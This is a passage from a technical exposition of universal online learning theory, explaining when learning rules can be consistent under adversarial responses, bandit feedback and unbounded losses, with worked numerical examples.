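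Counting links shows how a small $\delta$ prevents this. In a tree where each point has at most two successors, the number of points without a successor is one more than the number with two. Unless it belongs to a much-repeated input, a group with fewer than $H$ rounds contains at least one point without a successor, because otherwise it would extend through all $H$ levels. A point gets two successors only if its coin shows heads, which happens on average in at most $\delta T$ of the first $T$ rounds. In the example, 10,000 new inputs produce at most about 15 small groups on average. At 3.5 errors each, these groups add at most about 54 errors, or 0.5% of the rounds.

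A small $\delta$ also makes the rule slow to start. Until a coin first shows heads, every point except the latest new input has a successor and so has used up its free copy. The search for a model therefore always ends at the latest new input, however different it is from the current one. In the example, the first heads takes 700 tosses on average. The tree has enough points without successors to give most inputs a similar model only after heads have accumulated.

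### Combining accuracies

Now compare the rule for a single $\varepsilon$ with a fixed function $f$. If the loss is a metric, four sources of excess remain in the long run, and each adds at most $\varepsilon$ per round:

1. Hedge's regret in groups of at least $H$ rounds.
2. Small groups in the tree.
3. Groups for much-repeated inputs that are still short.
4. The distance from a value of $f$ to the nearest value in the net.

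The variation of $f$ within groups adds nothing in the limit, because the links group inputs at which $f$ takes similar values. At a given time, however, the bound on this variation includes the factor $2^u$, which can reach $2^{34}$, or about 17 billion, when $H = 35$. The random fluctuations of Hedge's losses total order $\sqrt{T \ln T}$, so their average over $T$ rounds tends to zero.

With two labels, the net causes no loss, so the bounds add up to $3\varepsilon$, or 0.3 errors per round for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. To reach zero, Blanchard and Jaillet run the rule for $\varepsilon = 1, 1/2, 1/4, \ldots$ and choose among these versions with a further variant of Hedge. The version with $\varepsilon = 2^{-i}$ joins at round $\lceil e^i \rceil$. Its weight depends on how its losses since then compare with the expected losses of the combined rule over the same rounds, so a newcomer does not suffer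 from having missed the start. Almost surely, from some round on, the combined rule's loss since a version joined exceeds that version's loss by at most

$$(2 + L + L^2)\sqrt{t \ln t}.$$

This tends to zero when divided by $t$. The combined rule's long-run excess is therefore no greater than that of any single version, and is at most zero.

After 10,000 rounds, ten versions are running, the finest with $\varepsilon = 1/512$. For two labels, this version has a horizon of about 91,000 levels, so it cannot have completed a group yet. Like Hanneke's theorem, the result concerns only the limit.

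The combined rule is universally consistent under every SMV sequence, for every totally bounded value space with a metric or power loss. Since SMV is necessary even for noiseless responses, the rule is also optimistically universal. For these value spaces, this answers Hanneke's open question of whether a single rule can handle unrestricted responses under every input sequence that is learnable with noiseless responses.

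### Countably many labels

An infinite set of labels with the 0-1 loss is not totally bounded, so there is no finite net for Hedge to use. Blanchard and Jaillet instead use a version of Hedge whose experts are only the labels that have already occurred in the group. A label that has occurred $m$ times has weight $e^{\eta m}$, and a label that has not occurred has weight zero.

The learner always errs when a new label first appears, but so does every other fixed label. Leaving the new label off the list until then adds at most one error in the comparison with it. If every response is a new label, the learner errs in every round, and the best fixed label is right exactly once. The proof must also show that new labels do not take too much weight from the labels that are performing well. It tracks the combined lead of the listed labels over the learner, and once this lead is large, adding a new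 label barely changes it.

For a learning rate $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln t_0/t_0}$ and any $T \ge t_0$, the expected number of errors in $T$ rounds exceeds that of the best single label by at most

$$1 + \frac{\ln 2}{\eta} + \frac{\eta\,(T + t_0)}{2}.$$

With $t_0 = T = 10{,}000$, the bound is about 446 errors, or 0.045 per round. Hedge with two labels and the same number of rounds has a bound of about 59. The formula for the first bound does not include the number of possible labels, so that bound holds even with infinitely many labels.

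The rest of the construction stays the same, with longer horizons:

| Responses | $\varepsilon$ | Candidate values in a group | Horizon $H$ | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 0.1 | 2 | 35 | 0.0014 |
| Two labels | 0.01 | 2 | 3,466 | 0.0000014 |
| Numbers from 0 to 1, absolute error | 0.1 | 10 | 116 | 0.00043 |
| Countably many labels | 0.1 | labels seen so far | 47,558 | 0.0000011 |

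The last row comes from a formula that Blanchard and Jaillet chose to simplify the proof, so a shorter horizon might be enough. With these changes, their rule also learns every SMV sequence when there are countably many labels. Other bounded value spaces need a substitute for Hedge that works within a fixed horizon, which exists only if the space has the property F-TiME.

For totally bounded value spaces and for countably many labels, the same input sequences are learnable whether the responses are noiseless or adversarial. The guarantee is weaker for adversarial responses, because only the learner's excess loss must be at most zero in the limit, and its loss may stay high. Suppose a user sorts mail by a strict rule but reverses the rule every other week, while the amount and kind of mail stay the same. Every fixed classifier is then wrong about half the time in the long run, so a filter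 that errs on half of all messages meets the guarantee. If the user stops reversing the rule, the best classifier makes no further errors, and the same filter's error rate has to fall to zero.

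## When adversarial responses shrink the set of learnable inputs

With two labels, Hedge gets close to the best fixed label within a number of rounds known in advance. In some bounded value spaces, no learning rule has such a guarantee, and adversarial responses reduce the learnable input sequences from all of SMV to CS. The set of learnable sequences can also shrink when the learner has only two actions but sees only the reward of the one it takes.

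### Finite-time mean estimation

Suppose there are no inputs, so that the learner competes only with the best single value. A value space has the property F-TiME (finite-time mean estimation) if for every tolerance $\eta > 0$ there are a horizon $T_\eta$ and a rule $g$ such that

$$\frac{1}{T_\eta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_\eta}\Big(\ell\big(g_t(y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1}),\,y_t\big)-\ell(y,y_t)\Big)\right]\ \le\ \eta$$

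for every sequence of responses $y_1, \ldots, y_{T_\eta}$ and every value $y$. The expectation is over the rule's own random draws. The horizon may depend on the tolerance, but not on the responses or on $y$. This is the demanding part of the definition, because in every separable metric space some rule matches each fixed value in the long run, though it may take longer for some values than for others.

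Every totally bounded space has the property. For numbers from 0 to 1 with absolute error and a tolerance of 0.1, ten evenly spaced values come within 0.05 of every number, and after 461 rounds Hedge's average loss is at most 0.05 above that of the best of the ten. A countable set of labels with the 0-1 loss also has the property, as shown by the version of Hedge that lists only labels it has seen.

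Some infinite-dimensional spaces have it too, such as the unit ball of a Hilbert space (the infinite-dimensional counterpart of Euclidean space) with distance as the loss. The learner starts at the centre and moves by $1/\sqrt T$ towards each response, returning to the nearest point of the ball if it steps outside. By the standard analysis of gradient descent, its regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt T$ in any number of dimensions, so 100 rounds are enough for a tolerance of 0.1.

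For bounded losses that are a metric or a power of one, Blanchard and Jaillet proved that F-TiME decides which input sequences are learnable with adversarial responses:

- If the value space has F-TiME, the learnable sequences are exactly those that satisfy SMV.
- If it does not, they are exactly those that satisfy CS.

An optimistically universal rule exists in both cases. The difference matters on every infinite input space, because every such space has sequences that satisfy SMV but not CS.

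### A bounded space without the property

Blanchard and Jaillet's example of a space without F-TiME has a block of values for each $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$. Block $k$ contains two kinds of values, which we can call strings and clues:

1. There are $2^k$ strings, one for each sequence of $k$ binary digits.
2. There are $4k$ clues, four for each position from 1 to $k$. A clue consists of a position, a digit (0 or 1) and a version (A or B).

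The distance between a clue and a string from the same block is 1/2 if the string has the clue's digit at the clue's position, and 1 otherwise. Any other two distinct values are at distance 1. The triangle inequality holds because any two nonzero distances sum to at least 1, and no distance exceeds 1.

For $k = 2$, the distances between strings and clues are as follows, for both versions of each clue.

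| String | Position 1, digit 0 | Position 1, digit 1 | Position 2, digit 0 | Position 2, digit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Now let the learner play two rounds. The response in round 1 is a clue for position 1, and the response in round 2 is a clue for position 2. Fair coin tosses determine the digit and the version each time. In either round, the learner has three options:

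- It can predict one of the four possible clues. It is right with probability 1/4 and otherwise loses 1, so its expected loss is 3/4.
- It can predict one of the four strings. The string has the right digit with probability 1/2, so the loss is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1, which again makes 3/4 on average.
- It can predict anything else and lose 1.

Every prediction therefore has an expected loss of at least 3/4, so the expected total over the two rounds is at least 1.5. Suppose the digits are 1 and then 0. The string 10 loses 1/2 in each round, or 1 in total. Round 1 shows that the best string begins with 1, but this doesn't help in round 2, where 10 and 11 are equally good guesses.

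Each clue needs two versions, because with only one the learner could guess between two clues and lose 1/2 on average, which is also the best string's average loss.

In block $k$, the same game lasts $k$ rounds, and the learner's expected excess over the matching string is at least 1/4 in each round. Since this expectation is over the coin tosses, at least one sequence of clues produces an average excess of at least 1/4 per round. For any proposed horizon, some block has a game of exactly that length, so F-TiME fails for every tolerance below 1/4.

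Different labels are also at distance 1 under the 0-1 loss, but a label can do well only if it occurs among the responses, so the learner can collect its candidates from the data. In the game with clues, the best value is a string, and strings never occur among the responses. The learner could run Hedge on all $2^k$ strings, but the game lasts only $k$ rounds, and Hedge's bound takes about $35k$ rounds to fall to 0.1 per round.

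### Too little time for each input

The doubling sequence $X_t = \lfloor \log_2 t \rfloor$ combines these games into a single learning problem. The input $m$ occurs $2^m$ times in a row, so let the responses to it be the game from block $2^m$, and let $f^*(m)$ be the string that matches the clues. Each input then lasts for exactly one game. The input 10, for example, lasts 1,024 rounds, but Hedge would need about 35,000 rounds to come within 0.1 per round of the best of the $2^{1024}$ strings.

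The learner's expected excess over $f^*$ is at least 1/4 in every round, which adds up to at least about 4,096 over the first 16,383 rounds. By Fatou's lemma, the expected long-run average excess is also at least 1/4, so every learning rule is inconsistent for some outcome of the coin tosses.

This difficulty does not arise when responses in the same value space are noiseless, because 2C1NN then learns every SMV sequence, as it does for every bounded metric or power loss.

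The clues do not depend on the learner's predictions, so arbitrary responses shrink the learnable set as much as adversarial ones do. But *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) shows that an adversary that reacts to the learner can be strictly harder to beat than one that does not, when the learner competes only with a limited class of functions and the adversary also chooses the distributions of the inputs.

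### Other inputs outside CS

Few sequences outside CS are as orderly as the doubling sequence. Blanchard and Jaillet, in *Supplement to "Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses"*, extract a similar pattern from each of them. By the definition of CS, there are sets $A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \cdots$ with no point in common and a number $\varepsilon > 0$ such that $\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu(A_i)] \ge \varepsilon$ for every $i$. From these, they choose sets $B_1, B_2, \ldots$ and times $t_1 < t_2 < \cdots$ in turn:

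1. Given $t_{p-1}$, they go far enough down the list to find a set $A_i$ that the inputs have very probably not entered by then.
2. They choose $t_p$ so late that, in the cases where the frequencies of all the $A_i$ stay high, this set has very probably made up a large share of all rounds at some time before $t_p$.
3. They remove a later $A_j$ from the set, which leaves $B_p$. The sets $B_p$ are disjoint, and each still reaches a share of at least $\varepsilon/4$.

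With probability at least $\varepsilon/4$, this works for every $p$ at once. In the space of strings and clues, the adversary can then play the game on the set $B_p$ from block $t_p$. When $B_p$'s share reaches $\varepsilon/4$, the learner's expected average excess is at least $\varepsilon/16$. If the inputs return to $B_p$ after $t_p$, the response is the matching string. The comparison function has no loss there, so the learner cannot make up for its earlier losses.

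For other spaces without F-TiME, the proof must handle a random stopping time. The set $B_p$ may reach the required share at any time between $t_{p-1}$ and $t_p$, which may be exponentially far apart. When F-TiME fails, there are responses that are bad for the learner after a fixed number of rounds, but the learner might be doing well when $B_p$ reaches its share. This difficulty did not arise with strings and clues, because the expected excess was at least 1/4 in every round.

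Blanchard and Jaillet therefore introduce a version of F-TiME with a random horizon $\tau$, which never exceeds a fixed bound. The rule may use private random draws to determine $\tau$, but $\tau$ may not depend on the responses. The requirement becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1\tau\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\Big(\ell\big(g_t(y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1}),\,y_t\big)-\ell(y,y_t)\Big)\right]\ \le\ \eta.$$

A fixed horizon is a special case, so F-TiME implies this version. The converse also holds, so a random horizon gives the learner no real advantage. Its proof turns a rule with a random horizon into one with a fixed horizon by running independent copies one after another. But simply repeating the original rule can fail. Suppose a run lasts 1 round or 100 rounds with equal probability, with an average excess of −0.5 in the short runs and 0.5 in the long ones. The expectation above is zero, but one run of each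 kind has a total excess of 49.5 over 101 rounds.

We can fix this by choosing each length with probability proportional to its original probability divided by the length. In the example, short runs become 100 times as likely as long ones, so 100 short runs together totaling −50 offset one long run totaling 50. Only the last run can be unfinished at the fixed horizon, and a long enough horizon makes its contribution as small as desired.

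The adversary can now use the learner's own rule against it. For each $p$, Blanchard and Jaillet construct a mean-estimation rule from it:

1. Draw an artificial input sequence from the distribution of the real one, given that all the sets $B_p$ behave as planned.
2. Run the learner on this sequence, and use its predictions on $B_p$ as the predictions for mean estimation.
3. Stop when $B_p$ reaches its share of the rounds. The number of predictions made on $B_p$ is $\tau$.

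Since the space lacks F-TiME, there are fixed responses and a fixed value $y_p$ for which this rule's expected average excess is larger than some $\eta$ that does not depend on $p$. The adversary gives these responses to the real inputs in $B_p$, and $f^*$ equals $y_p$ on that set. When the construction works as planned, the real inputs have the same distribution as the artificial ones, so the learner does just as badly on them. Each $t_p$ is also much larger than $t_{p-1}$, so gains in earlier rounds cannot offset the loss.

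### Rules for the two kinds of value space

For spaces without F-TiME, the optimistically universal rules resemble Hanneke's rule, which runs Hedge on a countable list of functions. For bounded metric losses, Hanneke's rule itself is enough. It is restricted to sequences in CS, but these are the only learnable sequences in such a space.

For spaces with F-TiME, Blanchard and Jaillet again group similar inputs by (1+δ)C1NN, but within each group they replace Hedge with the rule $g$ from the definition. The guarantee for $g$ applies only after exactly $T_\eta$ rounds, so they split each group into blocks of that length and start a new copy of $g$ in every block. Only the last block of a group can be incomplete. To make incomplete blocks a small part of the total, they cut the tree at larger intervals than before, every $\lceil T_\eta/\eta \rceil$ levels. For two labels and a tolerance of $\eta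 = 0.1$, $T_\eta$ can be 35, so they cut the tree every 350 levels, and $\delta$ is about 0.00014.

This rule is implicit in general, because F-TiME guarantees only that a suitable $g$ exists for each tolerance and does not provide one. The versions of Hedge provide it for totally bounded spaces and for countably many labels. For any other space, the designer must first solve mean estimation within a fixed horizon. The designer needs no description of the inputs, but must know the value space well enough to choose between the two constructions.

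### When the learner sees only one reward

An online shop shows each visitor one product and finds out only whether the visitor buys it. This is a contextual bandit problem. In round $t$, the learner sees an input $X_t$ (usually called the context), chooses an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t(a_t)$ between 0 and 1, but does not find out what the other actions would have paid. A spam filter, by contrast, can work out the loss of every possible prediction once it sees the true label. A function from inputs to actions is called a policy, and a learner is universally consistent if, for every measurable policy $\pi$,

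$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(r_t(\pi(X_t))-r_t(a_t)\Big)\ \le\ 0\quad\text{almost surely.}$$

Hedge can't be used directly because it needs the losses of all actions. Bandit algorithms estimate the missing ones. Roughly, they divide the observed loss by the probability of the chosen action and set the estimates for the other actions to zero. One such algorithm, EXP3.IX, has a regret of at most about 2,280 after 10,000 rounds with two actions, at 99% confidence. The corresponding bound for Hedge, which is given both losses, is about 211.

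The learnable input sequences depend on what the rewards may depend on:

| Reward model | What the distribution of a reward may depend on, besides the action |
|---|---|
| Stationary | The current input |
| Memoryless | The current input and the round number |
| Oblivious | All inputs so far |
| Prescient | The whole input sequence, including future inputs |
| Online | All inputs, actions and rewards so far |

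All of these except the first count as adversarial. For stationary rewards, *Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning* (Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet, 2023) shows that which sequences are learnable depends on the number of actions. With finitely many actions (at least two), the learnable sequences are those that satisfy SMV, as for noiseless responses with full feedback. With countably infinitely many, they are those that satisfy CS, and with uncountably many, no sequence is learnable. An optimistically universal rule exists in both the finite and countable cases.

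The doubling sequence shows why infinitely many actions make SMV insufficient. For each input $m$, let one action give reward 1 and all others give 0, and choose the rewarded action at random from $4^m$ candidates before the start. As in the game with clues, the input disappears too soon. It lasts $2^m$ rounds, so the learner finds the rewarded action with probability at most $2^{-m}$. With uncountably many actions, a learner can fail even if the input never changes. If one action, drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, gives reward 1 and all others give 0, the learner almost surely never finds it.

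For finitely many actions, Blanchard and colleagues use a new characterisation of SMV. A sequence satisfies SMV exactly when its first occurrences satisfy CS, that is, when CS holds after one deletes every repeated input but still divides by the total number of rounds. Their rule therefore combines two strategies:

- Generalisation is for inputs with few recent repetitions. The learner competes with a growing number of policies from a countable list, much as Hanneke's rule does.
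- Personalisation is for inputs with many recent repetitions. The learner runs a separate bandit algorithm for each of them and ignores all other inputs.

The rule sets aside some rounds to test which strategy earns more and adjusts the dividing line accordingly. These tests are informative when rewards are stationary, but an adversary can make one strategy look better during the tests and then change the rewards.

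### Why no single rule is enough

Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet (2023) proved in *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits* that no better test solves this problem. It affects the input spaces that have a non-atomic probability distribution, which is one that gives every single point probability zero, like the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$.

| Actions | Input space | Learnable, stationary rewards | Learnable, adversarial rewards | Optimistically universal rule for adversarial rewards |
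|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many, at least two | No non-atomic distribution (e.g. the integers) | SMV | SMV | exists |
| Finitely many, at least two | Has a non-atomic distribution (e.g. $[0,1]$) | SMV | All of CS, but not all of SMV | does not exist |
| Countably infinite | Any | CS | CS | exists |
| Uncountable | Any | none | none | not applicable |

On the integers, running a separate copy of EXP3.IX for each input is enough, just as running separate copies of Hedge is enough with full feedback. The same rule learns every deterministic SMV sequence on $[0,1]$. A rule that only generalises across inputs learns every CS sequence. An optimistically universal rule would have to learn all sequences of both kinds, and the proof shows that no rule does.

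The proof begins with a random input sequence that satisfies CS and consists of ever longer periods. A period contains:

1. A batch of $n$ new inputs, which are independent uniform draws from $[0,1]$.
2. Repetitions of the whole batch in the same order, until there have been $m$ passes. These passes together last as long as all earlier rounds.
3. A long run of one fixed input, for which every action pays 0.

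During the passes, a safe action always gives a reward of 3/4, and an uncertain action gives a reward of either 0 or 1. A fair coin toss for each input decides which, and the result stays the same in all $m$ passes. The next period has new tosses.

Trying the uncertain action on a new input lowers the reward by 1/4 on average, but the information may raise later rewards. With eight passes, a learner that tries it once and then uses the better action earns $1/2 + 7 \times 7/8 = 6.625$ per input on average, compared with 6 for always playing safe. But if the learner tries it on the whole batch, it is $n/4$ behind the safe policy at the end of the first pass, which for large $n$ is about 1/36 of a reward per round so far. It makes up the deficit later, but a deficit of this size returns in every period, so the limit superior of its average excess is at least 1/36. A universally consistent learner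 must therefore explore a vanishing share of the new inputs. Without gains from early exploration, it can't explore much in later passes either.

Once exploration is rare enough, the proof stops the random construction and fixes the inputs and rewards that have occurred so far. On this list, some policy chooses the better action for every input and earns 7/8 on average during the passes, while the learner earns little more than 3/4. The passes fill half of all rounds so far, so the policy leads by about 1/16 per round, and the proof guarantees at least 1/32. The procedure then repeats in a new stage with twice as many passes. New points become increasingly rare in the resulting fixed sequence, so it satisfies SMV, and a separate copy of EXP3.IX for each input learns it, but the original learner is behind at the end of every stage.

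With full feedback, a learner would see the uncertain action's reward while taking the safe one, and would know the better action from the second pass on. The two strategies conflict only because the learner must give up the safe action to see the uncertain action's reward. The rewards here do not depend on the learner's actions or on past inputs, so even memoryless rewards, the weakest adversarial model, rule out an optimistically universal rule.

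In practice, little may be lost, because Blanchard and colleagues also proved that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ a single rule has a long-run excess of at most $\varepsilon$ under all SMV sequences and all adversarial rewards. In the example, a learner with a tolerance of 0.01 can explore every new input if there are at least 25 passes, since the reward lost in the first pass, averaged over all rounds so far, is then less than 0.01. With full feedback, a variant of Hedge could combine rules for ever smaller tolerances into one with no excess in the limit, but with bandit feedback no such combination works for all SMV sequences.

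Some SMV sequences on $[0,1]$ are not learnable even by a rule built for them. In these sequences, different regions of the input space repeat their inputs on different time scales, so the conflict between generalisation and personalisation arises within a single sequence. For online rewards, Blanchard and colleagues found the exact condition for learnability. They divide the rounds from $2^u$ to $2^{u+1}-1$ into $2^i$ equal periods and keep a round only if its input has not yet occurred in the same period. A larger $i$ keeps more repetitions. A sequence is learnable exactly when some schedule, fixed in advance, raises $i$ without limit while the kept rounds still satisfy CS, with CS again measured relative to all rounds.

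For a doubling sequence on points of $[0,1]$, this procedure keeps at most $2^i$ of the $2^k$ rounds with the $k$-th point, so any schedule that raises $i$ much more slowly than $k$ works. Given a suitable schedule, a learner can generalise on the kept rounds and personalise on the rest. No single rule works for all learnable sequences, so the learner's designer has to know something about how fast the inputs repeat. Blanchard and colleagues left open the exact conditions for memoryless and oblivious rewards.

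## Unbounded losses with unrestricted responses

With a bounded loss, a learner can still succeed if it errs whenever it meets something new, as long as this happens rarely. Even rare errors can prevent success when the loss is unbounded, because a single one can outweigh all earlier rounds together. In *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Blanchard and colleagues proved that, for unbounded losses and noiseless responses, the learnable input sequences are exactly those that satisfy FS. The theorem holds for every separable metric input space and every unbounded near-metric loss, such as absolute or squared error on the real line.

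The optimistically universal rule is memorisation. If the input has occurred before, the rule repeats the earlier response, and otherwise it predicts a default value $y_0$. If a sequence contains only $D$ distinct points, the rule makes at most $D$ errors, so its largest loss $M$ is finite. The average loss after $T$ rounds is therefore at most $DM/T$, which tends to zero.

Both $D$ and $M$ may be enormous, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a given number of rounds. For example, there are only about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ different 64-bit inputs, so every sequence of them satisfies FS. But if the inputs are drawn uniformly at random, the first repetition typically comes after about five billion rounds, and until then a memorising learner always predicts the default value.

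### Rare inputs with large responses

The doubling sequence $X_t = \lfloor \log_2 t \rfloor$ satisfies SMV but not FS. It reaches a new point only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Let the responses be real numbers and the loss be absolute error. For each $k$, a fair coin toss decides before the first round whether $f^*(k)$ is 0 or $2^k$.

In round $2^k$, the learner sees the input $k$ for the first time, and the earlier responses carry no information about its coin. Any prediction is at least $2^{k-1}$ away from at least one of the two possible values. With probability at least 1/2, the learner therefore loses at least $2^{k-1}$ in this round, so its average loss over the first $2^k$ rounds is at least 1/2 even if it makes no errors in the other rounds. Because the coins are independent, this almost surely happens for infinitely many $k$.

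If a memorising learner predicts 0 for new points, its expected average loss is about 1 in round $2^k$ and falls to 1/2 by the end of the block, just before the next new point. Making new points rarer does not help, because if the $k$-th new point appears in round $n_k$, the coin flip can set the response to 0 or $n_k$, and the same argument applies. Only a sequence with finitely many new points is safe from responses that grow in this way.

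### Finitely many visited cells

For general input sequences, Hanneke again tosses one coin per cell of a countable partition, as in the proof that SMV is necessary. The new difficulty is that the gap between the two possible values must be fixed in advance, although the round in which the sequence first visits a cell may be random. Suppose that, with positive probability, the sequence visits infinitely many of the cells $A_1, A_2, \ldots$. The target function then comes from the following construction:

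1. For each $k$, choose a round $T_k$ so late that the probability of a first visit to $A_k$ after $T_k$ is below $2^{-k}$. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, this almost surely happens for only finitely many cells.
2. Choose two values whose loss from each other is at least $2cT_k$, where $c$ is the constant in the triangle inequality. Such values exist because the loss is unbounded.
3. Toss a fair coin to decide which of the two values $f^*$ takes on the whole of $A_k$.

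When the sequence first enters $A_k$, the learner's prediction has a loss of at least $T_k$ against at least one of the two values, so the loss in that round is at least $T_k$ with probability at least 1/2. For all but finitely many visited cells, the round number is at most $T_k$, so a loss of at least $T_k$ makes the average loss at least 1. Hanneke extends this bound to the limit using Fatou's lemma. This step requires bounded quantities, so he caps each such loss at the round number, which limits its contribution to the average to at most 1. Some outcome of the coin tosses therefore gives a function on which the learner is not consistent.

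A learnable sequence must therefore almost surely visit only finitely many cells of any countable measurable partition. Hanneke showed that this is equivalent to requiring that, for every measurable function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, the values $f(X_1), f(X_2), \ldots$ almost surely stay bounded. One such function is the loss between $y_0$ and $f^*(x)$, so on a learnable sequence the loss between $y_0$ and the noiseless responses almost surely stays bounded, although the bound may be random.

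### A random partition

It remains to show that every sequence that satisfies this partition condition also satisfies FS. The hard case is a random sequence in an uncountable space, where a partition cannot simply give every relevant point its own cell. For the interval $[0,1]$, Hanneke noted that it is enough to consider sequences that converge to a random limit, such as

$$X_t = U_0 + 2^{-t}\,U_t,$$

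where $U_0, U_1, \ldots$ are independent uniform draws from the numbers between 0 and 2/3. Almost surely, every round brings a new point. But if the cells are intervals, the limit $U_0$ almost surely lies inside one of them, and from some round on all inputs lie in that cell too. A suitable partition must interleave its cells at every scale, since the limit could be anywhere.

Two partitions that seem to do this have cells that are not measurable. One gives every point its own random cell number, equal to $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. Infinitely many distinct inputs would then almost surely receive infinitely many different numbers. But the first cell should fill half of every interval, whereas a measurable set fills either almost all or almost none of a sufficiently small interval around almost every point.

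The other uses Vitali's construction of a non-measurable set, which groups together real numbers that differ by a rational number and uses the axiom of choice to pick one representative from each group. A number belongs to cell $q$ if it exceeds its representative by the rational number $q$, so there are only countably many cells. If the representatives were random, two inputs would rarely share a cell. But a function that is constant on each cell need not be measurable, so the learner does not have to compete with it.

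Blanchard and colleagues replace the randomly chosen points by randomly placed short intervals. For inputs in $[0,1]$ that take infinitely many values with positive probability, they restrict attention to that event and do the following for each $k$:

1. Choose a round $N_k$ by which the sequence has very probably visited at least $4^{k+1}$ distinct points.
2. Choose a distance $\delta_k$ so small that the distinct points visited by round $N_k$ are very probably all more than $\delta_k$ apart.
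3. Scatter intervals of length $\delta_k$ uniformly at random, with a total length of about $2^{-(k+1)}$, and call their union $B_k$.

Each point then belongs to the cell of the last $B_k$ that contains it, if there is one. Two more cells hold the points in no $B_k$ and the points in infinitely many $B_k$, respectively.

Since the intervals are shorter than the gaps between the visited points, each interval contains at most one of them. The visited points in $B_k$ are therefore much like a random selection of individual points, as in the first idea, but $B_k$ is measurable. For $k = 5$, there are at least 4,096 visited points, and each lies in $B_5$ with probability about 1/64. About 64 of them should therefore lie in $B_5$, and the probability that none does is at most $e^{-64}$.

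In general, this probability is at most $e^{-2^{k+1}}$, so the sequence almost surely enters all but finitely many of the sets $B_k$. Any single input lies in $B_k$ with probability at most $2^{-k}$, so it almost surely lies in only finitely many of them. If the sequence visited only finitely many cells, one of these would have the largest index and no input would lie in any later $B_k$, a contradiction.

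The partition is random but independent of the inputs, so for at least one fixed partition, the inputs visit infinitely many cells with positive probability. This partition violates Hanneke's condition. The result also holds in Euclidean spaces of any dimension, because a measurable one-to-one map turns them into $[0,1]$ and neither condition depends on distances. For general separable metric spaces, the proof replaces the intervals with a random selection of small sets.

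Hanneke's earlier optimistically universal rule for unbounded losses had to search a countable list of functions for one that satisfied a series of constraints. Memorisation makes this search unnecessary. Memorisation even works for a learner that stops training, since under FS there is a last new point, and a learner that stops after it makes no further errors.

### Why i.i.d. inputs fail

I.i.d. inputs satisfy FS only if their distribution is concentrated on finitely many points. Blanchard calls the unbounded case "very restrictive" for reasons like this. Even when inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from $[0,1]$, no rule is universally consistent, including rules designed for that distribution.

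To see why, let $f^*$ be constant on each interval from $2^{-k}$ to $2^{-k+1}$, and let a fair coin toss decide whether its value there is 0 or $k\,2^{k+1}$. An input falls in this interval with probability $2^{-k}$, so the first such input arrives after more than $k\,2^k$ rounds with probability at most $e^{-k}$. On that input, the learner loses at least $k\,2^k$ with probability at least 1/2.

For $k = 10$, the interval runs from 1/1,024 to 1/512, and the value on it is 0 or 20,480. The first visit comes after about 1,000 rounds on average and almost certainly within 10,240. With probability at least 1/2, the learner then loses at least 10,240, which brings its average loss to at least 1. The same happens for infinitely many larger $k$.

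This does not contradict the consistency theorems for i.i.d. pairs, such as Cohen and Kontorovich's for MedNet, because those theorems assume that the response has a finite first moment. Here, the $k$-th interval contributes $2^{-k} \times \tfrac12 \times k\,2^{k+1} = k$ to the expected response, averaged over its coin, and these contributions sum to infinity.

Another way to avoid such functions is to compete only with a restricted class. *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for strong consistency with noiseless responses, including under unbounded metric losses. The obstacle is an "unbounded-gap" version of a Littlestone tree. A Littlestone tree is a branching series of inputs at which two different values remain possible whatever the earlier responses were. In the unbounded-gap version, the gaps between the two values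 have no upper limit. The coin-toss functions above have this structure because each new interval leaves two possible values that are farther apart than those for the previous interval.

### Noise and mean estimation

Under FS, noisy responses turn the problem into mean estimation, which is prediction without inputs. Suppose first that the responses to each input are independent draws from that input's own distribution. Blanchard and colleagues replace memorisation with a rule that predicts the value with the smallest total loss on past responses to the same input. If each input has some value with finite expected loss, the rule does as well in the long run as any fixed function.

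Adversarial responses follow no distribution, so the learner has to solve mean estimation against an adversary. Unlike F-TiME, this task has no fixed horizon, and the learner only has to bring its long-run average excess loss over each fixed value to zero or below.

For a loss that is an unbounded metric or a power of such a metric, Blanchard and Jaillet proved that learnability depends on whether adversarial mean estimation is possible. If it is, the learnable input sequences are exactly those that satisfy FS, and an optimistically universal rule exists. If it is not, no input sequence is learnable.

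For the first case, the learner runs a separate copy of the mean-estimation rule for each distinct input, and under FS there are only finitely many copies. An input that occurs finitely often adds a finite amount to the total loss, while the copy for an input that keeps recurring runs for an unlimited number of rounds.

For the second case, suppose some rule were universally consistent under a particular input sequence. A learner without inputs could then solve mean estimation by drawing an artificial input sequence from the same distribution, feeding it to this rule and using its predictions. So if mean estimation is impossible, even the constant sequence $X_t = 0$ is not learnable.

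### Absolute error

Blanchard and Jaillet proved that adversarial mean estimation is possible for every metric loss on a separable value space, without any limit on the responses. Hedge seems unsuited to this task, since its bound contains the largest possible loss. But what matters for regret is how much two predictions differ in loss. By the triangle inequality, for any predictions $\hat y$ and $y$ and any response $Y$,

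$$\big|\ell(\hat y, Y) - \ell(y, Y)\big| \ \le\ \ell(\hat y, y).$$

Under absolute error, predicting one unit away from the best value increases the loss by at most one unit, however far away the response is. If the response is a million, predicting 3 instead of 4 raises the loss from 999,996 to 999,997.

The algorithm uses this fact by keeping its candidate predictions fairly close together:

1. It fixes a list of values $y^0, y^1, y^2, \ldots$ that come arbitrarily close to every value.
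2. It admits $y^i$ as a candidate in round $\lceil \max(e^i, e^{\ell(y^0, y^i)}) \rceil$. In round $t$, all candidates therefore have an index of at most $\ln t$ and lie within $\ln t$ of $y^0$.
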